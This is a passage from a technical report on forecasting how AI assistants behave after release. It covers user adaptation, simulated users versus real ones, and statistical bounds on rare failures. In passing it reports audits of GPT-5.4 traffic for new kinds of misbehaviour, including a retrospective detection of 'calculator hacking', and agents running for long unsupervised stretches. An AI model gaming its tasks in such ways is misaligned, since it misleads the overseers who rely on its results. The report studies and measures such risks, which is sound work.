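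The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three systems without saying which: OpenAI's DALL-E 2, the newer DALL-E 3, or DALL-E 3 with GPT-4 rewriting each prompt out of view. The systems had no memory of earlier attempts, so any learning came from the participants. The researchers excluded people who sent too few prompts, kept repeating the same prompt or skipped the final survey, which left 1,893 participants and 18,560 prompts.

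The team scored each prompt by generating ten images from it and averaging their similarity to the target. They measured similarity using embeddings from CLIP, a network that gives similar images similar lists of numbers. A different measure, designed to match human judgements more closely, gave consistent results.

On average, DALL-E 3 users scored 0.0164 higher than DALL-E 2 users, or about 0.19 standard deviations. Their prompts were also 24% longer, and this difference grew over successive attempts. The extra words seemed to add description, since nouns and adjectives made up about the same share of both groups' prompts.

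Several weeks later, the researchers replayed the prompts from both groups through both models. They ran all the combinations at the same time so that later changes to the models couldn't distort the comparison. The table gives each combination's similarity to the target, relative to that of DALL-E 2 users' prompts run on DALL-E 2.

| Who wrote the prompts | Run on DALL-E 2 | Run on DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|
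| DALL-E 2 users | 0 | +0.0084 |
| DALL-E 3 users | +0.0020 | +0.0164 |

Running the prompts written for DALL-E 2 on DALL-E 3 raised the score by 0.0084, about half the total improvement. The other half came from the way DALL-E 3 users wrote their prompts. A developer who had replayed DALL-E 2's logs on DALL-E 3 before releasing it would therefore have predicted only about half the gain.

The split is even only when the model is changed first and the prompts second. In the other order, DALL-E 3 users' prompts add only 0.0020 on DALL-E 2, which was not statistically significant, and changing the model then adds 0.0144, or 88% of the total. About 0.006 of the gain appears only when the new prompts and the new model are combined, probably because DALL-E 2 couldn't make use of the extra detail. The even split is the relevant one for a forecast from old logs, because the developer has only old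 prompts to run on the new model.

GPT-4's rewriting of prompts removed 58% of DALL-E 3's advantage. GPT-4 often added unnecessary details or changed the meaning, which is a serious fault when the aim is to copy a particular image. Developers who update old logs by asking a model to rewrite them for a new system may have the same problem.

Participants at all performance levels seemed to benefit from adapting. The researchers found no clear evidence that stronger users gained more from it, though they had expected this. Weaker users did gain more from the new model itself.

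A better model doesn't always lead people to put more effort into their prompts. The paper models the quality of a result as 1 − e^(−θsx), where θ is the model's capacity, s the user's skill and x their effort, and subtracts k for each unit of effort. The user's best choice is then x = ln(θs/k) / (θs). The paper states that this rises with the model's capacity, but the formula rises only while θs is below about 2.7k. Above that, the best effort falls because a better model lets people get good results with less of it. With k = 0.1, raising θs from 0.2 to 0.9 reduces the best effort from 3.5 to 2.4. Users of a very capable assistant might therefore write shorter, vaguer requests, which could raise the rate of some unwanted behaviours.

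The experiment tested one pair of image models in short sessions, and it measured quality rather than misbehaviour. Nobody switched from one model to the other, so it can't show how long existing users take to drop old habits. Its strength is that it assigned people to models at random, so differences between the groups' prompts came from the models rather than from who chose them.

### Experienced and new users

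Field data shows larger changes over longer periods, but the causes are harder to identify. In Anthropic's study of how people supervise Claude Code, new users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's news report *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. *Measuring agent autonomy*, jc-aiwiki's summary of the study, puts the figure above 40% for people with at least 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, as the rate rose from 5% to about 9%. They may have moved from checking every step to watching for problems.

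These habits changed without being prompted by a new model. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest uninterrupted stretches of work (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45, and the increase was smooth across model releases. The median stayed at about 45 seconds, so a forecast based on typical use could have missed the change, even though an agent has the most opportunity to do damage during long unsupervised stretches.

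Product settings affect these figures too. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reprints text from the study, notes that Claude Code required manual approval by default, so part of the rise may reflect people changing the settings to suit themselves. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes a new default on most paid plans that lets the agent work for longer without manual review. New users now start by giving the agent much more autonomy than the study's new users did, so a developer can't use the old curve to predict how new customers will behave.

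In the March edition of its Economic Index, based on a million conversations, Anthropic found that long-term users attempted higher-value tasks and succeeded more often. It attributes their success to habits and strategies they developed over time.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Over that period, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the share spent operating software rose from 14% to 21%. Writing and data analysis together doubled to about 20%. Logs from October would therefore have poorly predicted the mix of work in April. The study can't separate the effects of better models, existing users learning and new kinds of users joining, although managers, salespeople and lawyers were among the fastest-growing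 groups outside software.

The same study rated, on a five-point scale, how much each user seemed to know about the task. In typical novice sessions, each prompt led to about five actions by Claude, compared with 12 in expert sessions. After the study adjusted for the type and value of the work, the month, the occupation and the model family, each step up the scale came with 9% more actions. That adds up to about 41% from the bottom of the scale to the top, much less than the raw difference of 140%. Most of the gap therefore seems to reflect differences in the work and the model, so raw comparisons between new and long-term users may also be misleading.

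### Learning and leaving

Only people who keep using a product become experienced users, so a difference between new and experienced users may come from learning, from some people leaving, or from both. Suppose that 20 of every 100 new Claude Code users always let it act without approval and the other 80 never do. If 50 of those 80 leave and nobody changes their habits, the share who let it act without approval still rises from 20% to 40% (20 of the remaining 50).

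People who struggle with a system may stop using it sooner. In Anthropic's study of expertise, novices abandoned 19% of the sessions that ran into trouble, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. People who abandon a session may still keep using the product, and the study classed them as novices by their knowledge of the task, not by how long they had been customers. But if many of them do stop using the product, later logs will contain fewer novices and make the system look more successful than it is for newcomers.

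Users can also switch products, which moves their activity to a different log. Anthropic reports that coding work has been moving from its chat product to more automated uses. The work that moves no longer appears in the chat logs, even though the customers may have stayed with Anthropic.

An analyst with records for the same people over time can separate the two effects. Let A₀ be the average for everyone at the start, S₀ the starting average for those who later stayed, and S₁ the later average for those same people. Then

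S₁ − A₀ = (S₁ − S₀) + (S₀ − A₀)

The first bracket is the change in the people who stayed, and the second is the effect of departures. Suppose new users as a whole delegate 20% of turns, while those who stay began at 28% and now delegate 40%. Then 12 points of the 20-point rise come from changed habits and 8 from departures.

The difference matters for schools. A customer who dislikes an assistant can stop using it, but a school may require pupils to use it in class. Departures would then have little effect, though pupils would still learn how to use the assistant.

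### Designs that measure adaptation

Replay in both directions needs logs from users of both models. The developer runs each model on each set of prefixes to fill in the four cells of the delegation table. The change from 0.4 to 1.0 in the new model's column is the effect of the new requests. The GPT-5-series study did part of this when it replayed GPT-5.4 on old and new prefixes to measure prefix error.

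A comparison of logs from January with logs from March also reflects seasonal changes, which Jahani's team avoided by running their groups at the same time. Opening messages give a cleaner comparison than later ones, but they don't show how users adapt within a conversation.

This design measures a release too late to forecast it, but it can help forecast the next one. A developer who found that new requests had multiplied failure rates by between 1.0 and 2.5 in earlier releases could apply that range to the failure rate in the next replay. The range would be less useful if the next release changed the product more than earlier ones did. OpenAI lists new tools and major product changes among the events that could make old traffic a poor guide.

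A developer can see how quickly people adapt by following a cohort of everyone who started in the same week and tracking what they ask for, including the last requests of people who leave. The developer can separate the effect of experience from that of the time of year by comparing, in the same week of January, pupils who started in September with pupils who have just started. The two groups may still differ, since schools that join early are probably keener. This method also requires records that link each person's conversations, which some schools won't allow.

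A staggered release deals with both problems if the order is random. Suppose 40 schools use an old assistant, and the developer gives the new one to 20 of them in September and the rest in January. By November, pupils in the early schools ask for complete pieces of work in 50% of turns, up from 20%. In the schools that are still waiting, the share has also risen, from 20% to 28%, because of end-of-term essays. The new assistant therefore accounts for 22 of the 30 points.

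The trial should assign whole schools at random, because classmates share tips and a pupil with the old assistant might copy requests from a friend with the new one. This is less precise than assigning pupils individually. If 5% of the variation between pupils comes from differences between schools, 1,000 pupils in 20 schools of 50 provide about as much information as 290 unrelated pupils. The trial also has to last until the weekly figures stop trending up or down, since pupils may try many things in the first week that they never do again.

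A small trial usually measures what people ask for more precisely than how often the system fails. In the delegation example, 400 independent turns with the new model would give an estimate of 50% for the delegated share, plus or minus 5 points. Multiplying by the 2% failure rate from replay gives a forecast of 1.0 failures per 100 turns, plus or minus 0.1, if the new tasks are as hard as the old ones. The same 400 turns would contain about four failures, which is consistent with any rate from about 0.3 to 2.6 per 100 turns.

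When no trial is possible, the developer should publish a range and state its assumptions. In this case, the forecast could run from 0.4 failures per 100 turns if habits don't change to 1.0 if users delegate half their turns, or to 1.6 if the extra tasks are also twice as likely to fail. Simulated users who react to the new model's replies might help narrow the range. The developer can also state that, with a 2% failure rate, the new model causes fewer failures than the old one only while users delegate less than 40% of their turns.

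## Simulating users the logs do not contain

A simulated user is a language model that plays the human side of a conversation. Developers need one when the target users will send requests that don't appear in the logs, because there is nothing to replay or reweight. They also need one when a behaviour develops over many turns, because replay generates only one new reply. A simulated user can respond to that reply and continue the conversation for as long as the developer wants.

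The schools developer's logs contain no questions about school rules, and pupils may keep rephrasing a request until the assistant writes their essay. The developer can simulate pupils and collect the assistant's real replies, but the accuracy of the forecast depends on how closely the simulated messages match what pupils would send.

### Building a simulated user

In the simplest method, a prompted persona, the developer gives an ordinary chat model a description of a person and a goal, and asks it to write that person's messages. τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents, works this way. Its simulated customer receives instructions, such as which item to return, and reveals the details gradually. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) points out that this customer ends the conversation only after achieving the goal, so it can never lose interest. Personas need no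 logs, so they suit completely new users, but the model has to make up whatever the description leaves out.

Another method is to train a model on the user's side of real conversations, so that it predicts the next user message instead of the assistant's reply. UserLM-8b, for example, was trained on WildChat. Such a model can reproduce habits like writing short messages and leaving out details, but these habits come from the people in the logs, so logs from adults would produce a simulator of adults.

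A developer can also have a simulator continue a real conversation, which keeps the opening realistic. The simulator reads the start of a logged conversation and the new assistant's reply, then writes the next user message. The schools developer could start from the 400 real requests in its pilot and simulate only the user messages that follow.

### The order of work

1. Define the groups. Choose traits that could affect the behaviour and whose shares in the target population are known, such as age band.
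2. Set the goals. A language model can extract goals from logged conversations, but goals for missing uses have to come from a pilot, teachers or pupils. Some simulated users should have a reason to give up.
3. Generate the conversations, using the same assistant settings and tools that the new users will have.
4. Compare the simulated users with real ones whose conversations played no part in building the simulator.
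5. Correct the results with a sample of real target users.
6. Estimate the overall rate by multiplying each group's corrected rate by its expected share of replies.

The number of goals limits how much the developer can learn from extra conversations. With ten thousand conversations based on 50 goals, the developer can estimate precisely how the system behaves for those 50 goals, but much less precisely how it behaves across everything pupils might want.

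### Real and simulated customers

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), Zhou, Sun and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University had 451 people play the customer in τ-bench's 165 airline and retail tasks, then ran the same tasks with 31 simulators in the same role. The agent was always GPT-5.2, so the comparison isolates the effect of the customer.

The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. A developer who relied on the simulator with the highest success rate would expect the agent to fail in 22.2% of conversations instead of 36.4%, underestimating the failure rate by a factor of 1.6. The agent succeeded more often with most general-purpose models than with people. It succeeded less often with four models that developers had trained to simulate users or sound human, but Zhou and colleagues think this was because those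 models struggled to follow the complex instructions.

| Share of customer messages that | People | GPT-4o as customer |
|---|---|---|
| Are short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Contain polite wording | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Switch to a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Hindustan Times' *When AI plays the customer* compares two conversations from the study, one with a person as the customer and one with GPT-4o. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, the person typed only those, then wasn't sure which order the return was for, and the conversation took eight turns. GPT-4o answered in full sentences, thanked the agent and finished in three turns. Because simulators tend to supply complete information and stay calm, the agent gets little practice with vague or impatient customers.

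A simulator that writes like a person can still produce an unrealistic success rate for the agent. Zhou and colleagues grouped the tasks by difficulty, measured the gap in each group between the agent's success rates with simulators and with people, and averaged the gaps. This calibration error was 9.6 percentage points for GPT-4o, close to the 8.1 points between separate groups of people, even though GPT-4o had one of the least human writing styles. GPT-5.1 wrote more like a person, but its error was 17.2 points. Developers who want to forecast an outcome should therefore compare that outcome directly between simulated and real users.

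Better instructions may not solve the problem. In a small test on 50 tasks, the researchers used their own findings to write a more realistic persona for GPT-5-mini. Some features moved closer to human behaviour, but the calibration error rose from 18 to 29 points.

The definition of success matters too. Participants rated as successful 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench's automatic check scored as failures. A developer could therefore match the benchmark's success rate exactly and still poorly predict how many customers will feel that the agent helped them.

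### Simulated coders and writers

The participants in the Carnegie Mellon study were playing roles. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) instead compared 24 simulators with WildChat users who brought their own coding and writing tasks. GPT-4o extracted the goal of each logged conversation, and the simulators pursued those goals with a fixed assistant.

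Another model then described how each user made requests, responded to answers, gave background information and wrote. The researchers converted the descriptions into embeddings and sorted them into 500 clusters. If P(c) and Q(c) are the shares of real and simulated conversations in cluster c, and M is the average of P and Q, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is

JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ_c P(c) log[P(c) / M(c)] + ½ Σ_c Q(c) log[Q(c) / M(c)]

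It is zero when the shares match in every cluster. To find the normal level of variation, the researchers also compared real users with other real users who had similar goals.

| Compared with real users | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Other real users | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| UserLM-8b | 0.349 | 0.411 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 combined | 0.226 | 0.459 |
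| Gemini 3.1 Pro and UserLM-8b combined | 0.251 | 0.401 |

The researchers combined two simulators by choosing one at random to write each conversation. This can help when the two have different faults, because behaviour that one produces too often may be rare in the other. The gain was modest, and the best pair in the table still had about eight times the normal divergence for coding and 20 times for writing. Combining two similar simulators, Gemma 4 31B and Claude Haiku 4.5, gave a worse result than using Gemma alone. UserLM-8b had an advantage because its training data overlapped with the WildChat conversations in the test.

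When simulating coding users, Gemini was good at asking for alternatives and rejecting solutions that didn't work. But it rarely wrote terse commands as real users did, and it added greetings, thanks and farewells. A simple classifier distinguished real from simulated users with at least 90.9% accuracy for every simulator. As with the earlier classifier for pupils' inputs, that accuracy doesn't measure how much the behaviour rate would change.

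The results also depend on the task. One trained simulator, humanlm-opinion, almost matched Gemini on coding but had the lowest overall score in Zhou's main results. A simulator that simulates programmers well may therefore be a poor choice for shoppers or pupils.

### Customers who lose interest

Unlike someone playing a customer, who has been told what to want, a real customer can decide not to buy. Chen studied that decision using 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service. Most of these customers were parents looking for a partner for their adult child. In 793 of the conversations, the customer eventually paid.

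The main test used 374 conversations. At up to three points in each one, Claude received the conversation so far and the customer's profile, and wrote the customer's next message. A language model then rated the real and simulated messages from 0 (resisting) to 4 (deciding to buy). Among customers who never bought, 25.1% of real messages showed resistance, compared with 13.5% of simulated ones. Only 21.9% of the real messages seemed to consider a purchase, compared with 40.1% of the simulated ones. For example, the simulated customer might ask the price when the real customer had said they were busy.

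Chen then told the simulator that it could be bored, impatient or uninterested. The table shows how far the simulated messages were above or below the real ones on the five-stage scale.

| | Customers who never bought | Customers who bought |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary persona | +0.40 | +0.09 |
| Persona told it could lose interest | +0.10 | −0.19 |

Chen concludes that the instruction moved the error from one group to the other without removing it, because the simulator still couldn't tell who should lose interest. But even a perfect simulator would show some of this pattern. Suppose 100 customers have identical conversations up to a certain point. Fifty then resist by saying they are busy, and never buy. The other 50 ask the price, and 25 of them buy. A perfect simulator can't know who will buy later, so it would produce each reply half the time for buyers and non-buyers alike. Among the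 75 non-buyers, 67% of real replies would show resistance, compared with 50% of simulated ones. Among the 25 buyers, the figures would be 0% and 50%.

For a forecast about all customers, the average error matters more. Non-buyers made up 72% of the full dataset, and with that mix the ordinary persona was too keen by about 0.31 of a stage, while the persona with the extra instruction was too keen by only 0.02. The instruction may therefore have been quite useful for forecasting averages, though not for predicting which customers would leave.

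After a sales pitch, 45.3% of real messages suggested that the customer was considering a purchase, compared with 75.2% of the ordinary persona's messages. This finding is more worrying, and it doesn't depend on later purchases. A company that tested its agents on these simulated customers would overestimate the value of pitching. The study covers one service, relies on a language model's labels and simulates one message at a time, so the size of the error in a full conversation is unknown.

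### Errors that differ between groups

A simulator can give the right average and still be wrong about particular groups. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 of τ-bench's retail tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent. They chose tasks on which the agent's success with simulated customers ranged evenly from 0% to 100%, so the simulated average was 50%. The table covers people aged 18 to 34.

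| Group | Success with people | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| India | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Nigeria | 43.7% | 17.6 |
| Kenya | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 41.0% | 18.9 |

The simulated customer was the same in every row, with no dialect or nationality. The study therefore shows how well one generic customer represents different groups, but it doesn't test personas written for each group.

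The clearest difference was between the two American dialects. Across all ages, the agent succeeded on 50.6% of tasks with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE), and the gap remained after adjusting for age, education and experience with AI. Among people aged 55 and over, the gap was 19 points, although the AAVE group had only 22 participants. Differences in success between countries were not statistically significant. With about 40 people per group, even a perfect simulator would have a calibration error of several points, so the differences in the last column are also uncertain.

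The way tasks were chosen may also exaggerate some errors. On tasks where the agent had failed five times out of five with simulated customers, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with Americans. But an agent with a true success rate of 20% on a task would fail five times in a row about a third of the time, so some of these tasks were probably easier than they looked.

The choice of simulator can matter almost as much as the choice of group. When the researchers replaced Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4.5 as the simulated customer, the agent's success on all 115 retail tasks rose from 67.0% to 75.9%. Seshadri and colleagues also compared matched samples of 45 failed conversations, and blamed the customer alone for 62.2% of failures with people and 40.0% with simulators. A developer who studied only the simulated failures could spend too much time on the agent's mistakes and overlook instructions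 that confuse people.

Medical simulations have similar weaknesses. *Multi-Stage Patient Role-Playing Framework for Realistic Clinical Interactions* (2026) reports that simulated patients tend to be polite, organised and medically coherent, and show little of real patients' emotion and variety. *Do LLMs Triage Like Clinicians?* (2025) found that GPT-4o's simulated patients closely resembled three physicians playing patients. This is a weak check because a frightened patient may leave out symptoms that a physician knows are important.

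### What simulation can do before release

The best argument for simulation is that it can reveal a failure before anyone gets hurt. If an assistant gives dangerous dieting advice to a simulated 12-year-old, the developer can fix the problem without exposing a real child to it. The simulated child doesn't have to be typical, because the aim is to find out whether the failure can happen, not how often it will. Simulation can also cover situations that are too rare or sensitive for a small pilot.

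Simulation is also useful for comparing designs. A developer can run 20 versions of an assistant with the same simulated pupils, repeat the test after every change, and show only the best few to real pupils. If the simulator inflates every version's score by 10 points, the ranking will still be right. *Do LLMs Triage Like Clinicians?* found that the results for different AI doctors followed largely the same pattern when DeepSeek-Chat replaced GPT-4o as the simulated patient.

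But a ranking can be wrong if the simulator's faults favour one design. Suppose one version gives hints and another gives full solutions. Simulated pupils finish their homework 90% of the time with hints and 85% with solutions. If 40% of real pupils lose patience with the hints and leave, and 90% of the rest finish, only 54% will finish with that version, and the ranking will probably reverse. A second simulator whose pupils are also too patient would give the same wrong ranking. Zhou's and Seshadri's studies can't show how often such errors occur, because each tested people with only one agent.

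Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulators to compare designs widely, then having people complete a smaller set of tasks that includes easy and hard ones from every area. The developer can report whether the designs rank in the same order with people as with simulators. In the Hindustan Times article, the software engineer Spurthi Tallam proposes three checks against real records: whether simulated users behave like real ones, whether they react to the agent as real ones do, and whether they pick the same winner from pairs of agents. A simulator that passes only the last check can still help choose a design, but not forecast its success rate. She adds that the records must include dropped calls and chats that users abandoned after one message, since otherwise they will contain too few people who gave up.

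### Correcting a simulator with a small human sample

Suppose the schools developer wants to know how often the assistant will write a pupil's whole essay. The assistant does this in 30% of 10,000 simulated conversations. The developer then observes a random sample of 200 real pupils and separately simulates each one using that pupil's profile and goal.

| | Simulated pupil got an essay | Simulated pupil didn't | Total |
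|---|---|---|---|
| Real pupil got an essay | 50 | 40 | 90 |
| Real pupil didn't | 14 | 96 | 110 |
| Total | 64 | 136 | 200 |

Let f be 1 if a simulated pupil got an essay and y be 1 if a real one did. The simplest correction adds the average error in the sample of n pupils to the average of the N simulated conversations:

R̂ = (1/N) Σⱼ fⱼ + (1/n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − fᵢ) = 30% + (45% − 32%) = 43%

This removes the simulator's bias, but the standard error is 3.6 percentage points, compared with 3.5 for the 200 real pupils alone. The simulator was wrong about 54 of the 200 pupils, which is too many for the simulated conversations to add any precision.

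Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Augmented Inference of LLM-generated Data for Market Research*, propose using the simulated result as a clue to the real one. In the table, 78% of pupils whose simulated version got an essay also got one themselves, compared with 29% of the others. Applying those rates to the 10,000 simulated conversations gives

0.30 × 78% + 0.70 × 29% ≈ 44%

The standard error is now about 3.1 points, the same as for a sample of roughly 250 real pupils. The gain would be larger if the simulator predicted individuals more accurately.

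Lu and colleagues prove that, in large samples, their method can't do worse than using the human data alone, however biased the simulator is. In a survey about vaccine preferences, a language model predicted people's choices with only 54% accuracy. The method still cut the number of human answers needed by more than 75%, partly because it also used the model's written reasoning. The guarantee holds only if the people to observe are chosen at random. If the developer picks the pupils who are easiest to predict, the simulated data can make the estimate less precise.

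How much correction a simulator needs can vary even within one project. Lu and colleagues describe digital twins, simulations of particular survey respondents, that predicted purchases 30% of the time when the true figure was 44%. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* analysed data from the same project and found a much smaller gap, 43.1% against 44.1%, perhaps because it used a different version of the twins. In that analysis, the twins' purchases correlated strongly with people's (0.86), but the correlation was only about 0.39 on a question that tests a common reasoning error. The developer therefore needs human data on the specific behaviour it wants to forecast.

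### When the human sample is not random

Some invited pupils will refuse to take part. Doubly robust estimation can allow for this by taking its weights from a response model, which predicts who will take part. Its outcome model can use the simulated result. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* simulated a change in the population mix and the three other situations below. The table shows how often the 95% interval contained the true value.

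| | Participation depends on recorded traits | Simulated answers differ from people's | Participation depends on the outcome itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models right | 95.1% | 95.1% | 0% |
| Only the response model right | 99.9% | 99.9% | 0% |
| Only the outcome model right | 92.6% | 93.5% | 0% |
| Both models wrong | 81.3% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

In the first two columns, one correct model was enough to keep the average error small, but the intervals were wider than necessary when only the response model was correct and slightly too narrow when only the outcome model was. In another test, where the analysts drew a random sample, the intervals' coverage with only the outcome model correct fell to 88.2%.

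The last column describes the most serious problem for the schools developer. Pupils who get the assistant to write their essays may be the ones who refuse to let anyone watch. If so, the sample will contain too few of them, and neither the simulator nor the correction can make up for the shortage. The paper found the same failure with real survey data. When answers were hidden in a way that depended on the answers themselves, estimates of how warmly Americans felt towards each party were off by more than five points on a 100-point scale.

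To model who takes part, the developer also needs a list of everyone it invited, including those who refused. Agreement between simulators can't replace data from real people, because simulators can agree on how groups rank and still get the values wrong. In the same survey, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Falcon-40B all correctly ranked Democrats, independents and Republicans by how warmly they felt towards the Democratic Party, but their estimates for Democrats were 90, 84 and 55, while the true average was 73.

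### Adding simulated uses to the forecast

Simulation is safest when it fills a small gap in the logs. Suppose questions about school rules will make up 5% of replies in schools, and the assistant invents a fact in 1,000 of every 100,000 simulated replies to them. If the earlier forecast of 317.5 applies to the other 95%, the overall rate is

0.95 × 317.5 + 0.05 × 1,000 ≈ 352 per 100,000

If the true rate is half or twice the simulated rate, the total will still be between 327 and 402. But if the missing questions made up 60% of use, the same error would put the total between 427 and 1,327, and the developer would learn more by spending the next month on a pilot than on improving the simulator.

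## Rare behaviours and small groups of users

The behaviours that schools fear most, such as encouraging self-harm, may not appear in the logs. If a developer finds no cases in 200,000 replies, the true rate could still be above zero. How high it could be depends on how many replies the developer checked and how well the logs represent the new users.

### How much data a claim of absence needs

If a behaviour has a true rate p and replies are independent, the chance of seeing no cases in n replies is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

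(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

If a behaviour never appears in 200,000 logged replies, the 95% upper bound on its rate is about 1.5 per 100,000. An assistant that sends a million replies a day could still show it up to 15 times a day.

The bound also assumes that the grader catches every case. If it catches only half, the bound doubles to 3 per 100,000.

Detecting very rare failures takes far more data than this. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in every ten million conversations. A replay of one million conversations would contain 0.1 cases on average and miss the failure about 90% of the time. The developer would need to replay 30 million conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

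### Why a new population loosens the bound

A behaviour that is rare overall may be common within a small group. Suppose nobody has found a case of the behaviour in 200,000 logged replies, 200 of which answered requests in Polish. Suppose also that Polish will account for 5% of replies in a school district with many Polish-speaking families.

| | Logged replies | Upper bound per 100,000 | Share in the district | Most it could add to the overall rate |
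|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish | 200 | 1,500 | 5% | 75 |
| Other languages | 199,800 | 1.5 | 95% | 1.4 |

The Polish replies alone allow up to 75 cases per 100,000 overall, 50 times the bound for the original logs. The general rule for zero cases is

upper bound ≈ 3 × (largest weight) / n

because the behaviour could occur only in the group with the largest weight. Polish has a weight of 50 here. If the schools differed from the logs only in topic, the largest weight would be 3.75, for homework, and the bound would be 5.6 per 100,000.

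With these weights the effective sample size is about 58,800, and dividing 3 by it gives a bound of 5.1 per 100,000. That bound is about 15 times too low because it doesn't allow for the possibility that the behaviour occurs only in Polish.

To bring the Polish contribution down to 1.5 per 100,000, the developer would need about 10,000 Polish replies without a case. Generating 50 new replies to each of the 200 logged requests would produce that many replies, but it would show only how the model handles those requests. Translating other logged requests into Polish would test how the model responds to Polish, but not how it responds to what Polish-speaking pupils ask.

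Even the bound of 1.5% may be too optimistic. If the 200 replies went to only ten people, and the behaviour depends mostly on the person, the developer has closer to ten independent observations than 200. Zero cases among ten people is compatible with the behaviour affecting up to 26% of users.

### The smallest rate at which an audit would find something new

These bounds apply to a behaviour that the grader already looks for. An audit for unknown behaviours needs more cases, since one odd reply may not stand out. Williams and colleagues calculated how common a new type of misbehaviour would have to be for their audit of GPT-5.4's real traffic to find it. They looked for the smallest rate θ that satisfies

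Pr[Binomial(N, θ) < m] ≤ α / M

- N is the sample size, about 700,000 conversations.
- m is the number of occurrences the audit needs in order to notice a new type, which they set at ten.
- M is the largest number of new types they expected, also ten.
- α is the acceptable chance of missing any of them, 5%.

Each type can therefore have at most a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than ten times. That requires an average of 20 occurrences in 700,000, or 2.86 per 100,000. The audit found no new type, so under these assumptions any new type that existed was rarer than 2.86 per 100,000. If the team had been looking for one known behaviour and found no cases, the bound would have been 0.43 per 100,000.

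The calculation assumes that the audit finds every type that occurs at least ten times, which nobody has shown. The one success was in detecting calculator hacking retrospectively, and at its GPT-5.4 rate that would occur about 250 times in a sample of this size. If a type had to occur 50 times for the audit to find it, the threshold would rise to 10 per 100,000.

The threshold also applies to the traffic as a whole. If a group supplied 0.1% of the sample, or 700 conversations, a behaviour found only in that group would need to appear in nearly 3% of its conversations to reach the threshold.

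### Oversampling risky requests

Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions could estimate rarer failures by sampling more of the contexts where misbehaviour is likely, then correcting for the imbalance. Suppose a behaviour occurs in 1 of every 100,000 replies, and a classifier can identify the 1% of requests that account for 90% of the cases. If the developer can grade 200,000 replies, a random sample would contain about 2 cases on average, while a sample drawn only from the flagged requests would contain about 180.

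| | Uniform sample | Half from risky requests |
|---|---|---|
| Replies to risky requests | 2,000 | 100,000 |
| Expected cases among them | 1.8 | 90 |
| Replies to other requests | 198,000 | 100,000 |
| Expected cases among them | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The uniform sample would contain two cases on average, though any number from zero to five would be normal. With oversampling, the developer multiplies each group's rate by its real share of requests. Risky requests have a share of 0.01 and a rate of 90 per 100,000, so they contribute 0.9 cases per 100,000 requests, give or take 0.2. If schools will send three times as many risky requests, that contribution rises to 2.7 per 100,000.

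But the developer knows less about the requests the classifier labelled safe. Finding no cases there gives a bound of 3 per 100,000, compared with 1.5 from the uniform sample. Oversampling therefore gives a much better estimate of the risks the classifier detects, but a weaker check on those it misses. It also requires about 10 million logged requests, since only about one in 100 is risky and the developer wants 100,000 risky ones.

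OpenAI has a sampling method called LASER (Logistic Augmented Sampling over Embeddings, Recursively). It combines logistic classifiers, simple models that estimate a probability, with reasoning models to find the most useful data for safety evaluation. Any rate calculated from data selected this way would need the same correction.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest requests

A plain sample of n requests can't distinguish between failure rates far below 1/n. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) point out that the sample average would almost always be zero whether the true probability was 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰. One way round this is to measure how close each request comes to causing a failure.

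Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this a request's elicitation probability. It is the chance that the model shows the behaviour when it answers that request. A request may produce a safe reply today and still have a 1% chance of producing a harmful one tomorrow. The researchers use the riskiest requests in a small sample to predict how risky the worst request in a much larger deployment will be:

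1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each request in the sample.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores, and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high: ln(share) = aψ + b.
4. For a deployment of n requests, set the share to 1/n and solve for the score: ψ(n) = −(ln n + b) / a.
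5. Convert the score back to a probability: p(n) = exp(−exp(−ψ(n))).

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. It describes the upper tail of many distributions, though not all. In practice, −ln p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold. In this invented example, the factor is 0.75:

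| Number of requests | Elicitation probability of the worst one |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 0.01% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 0.1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 0.56% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 2.1% |

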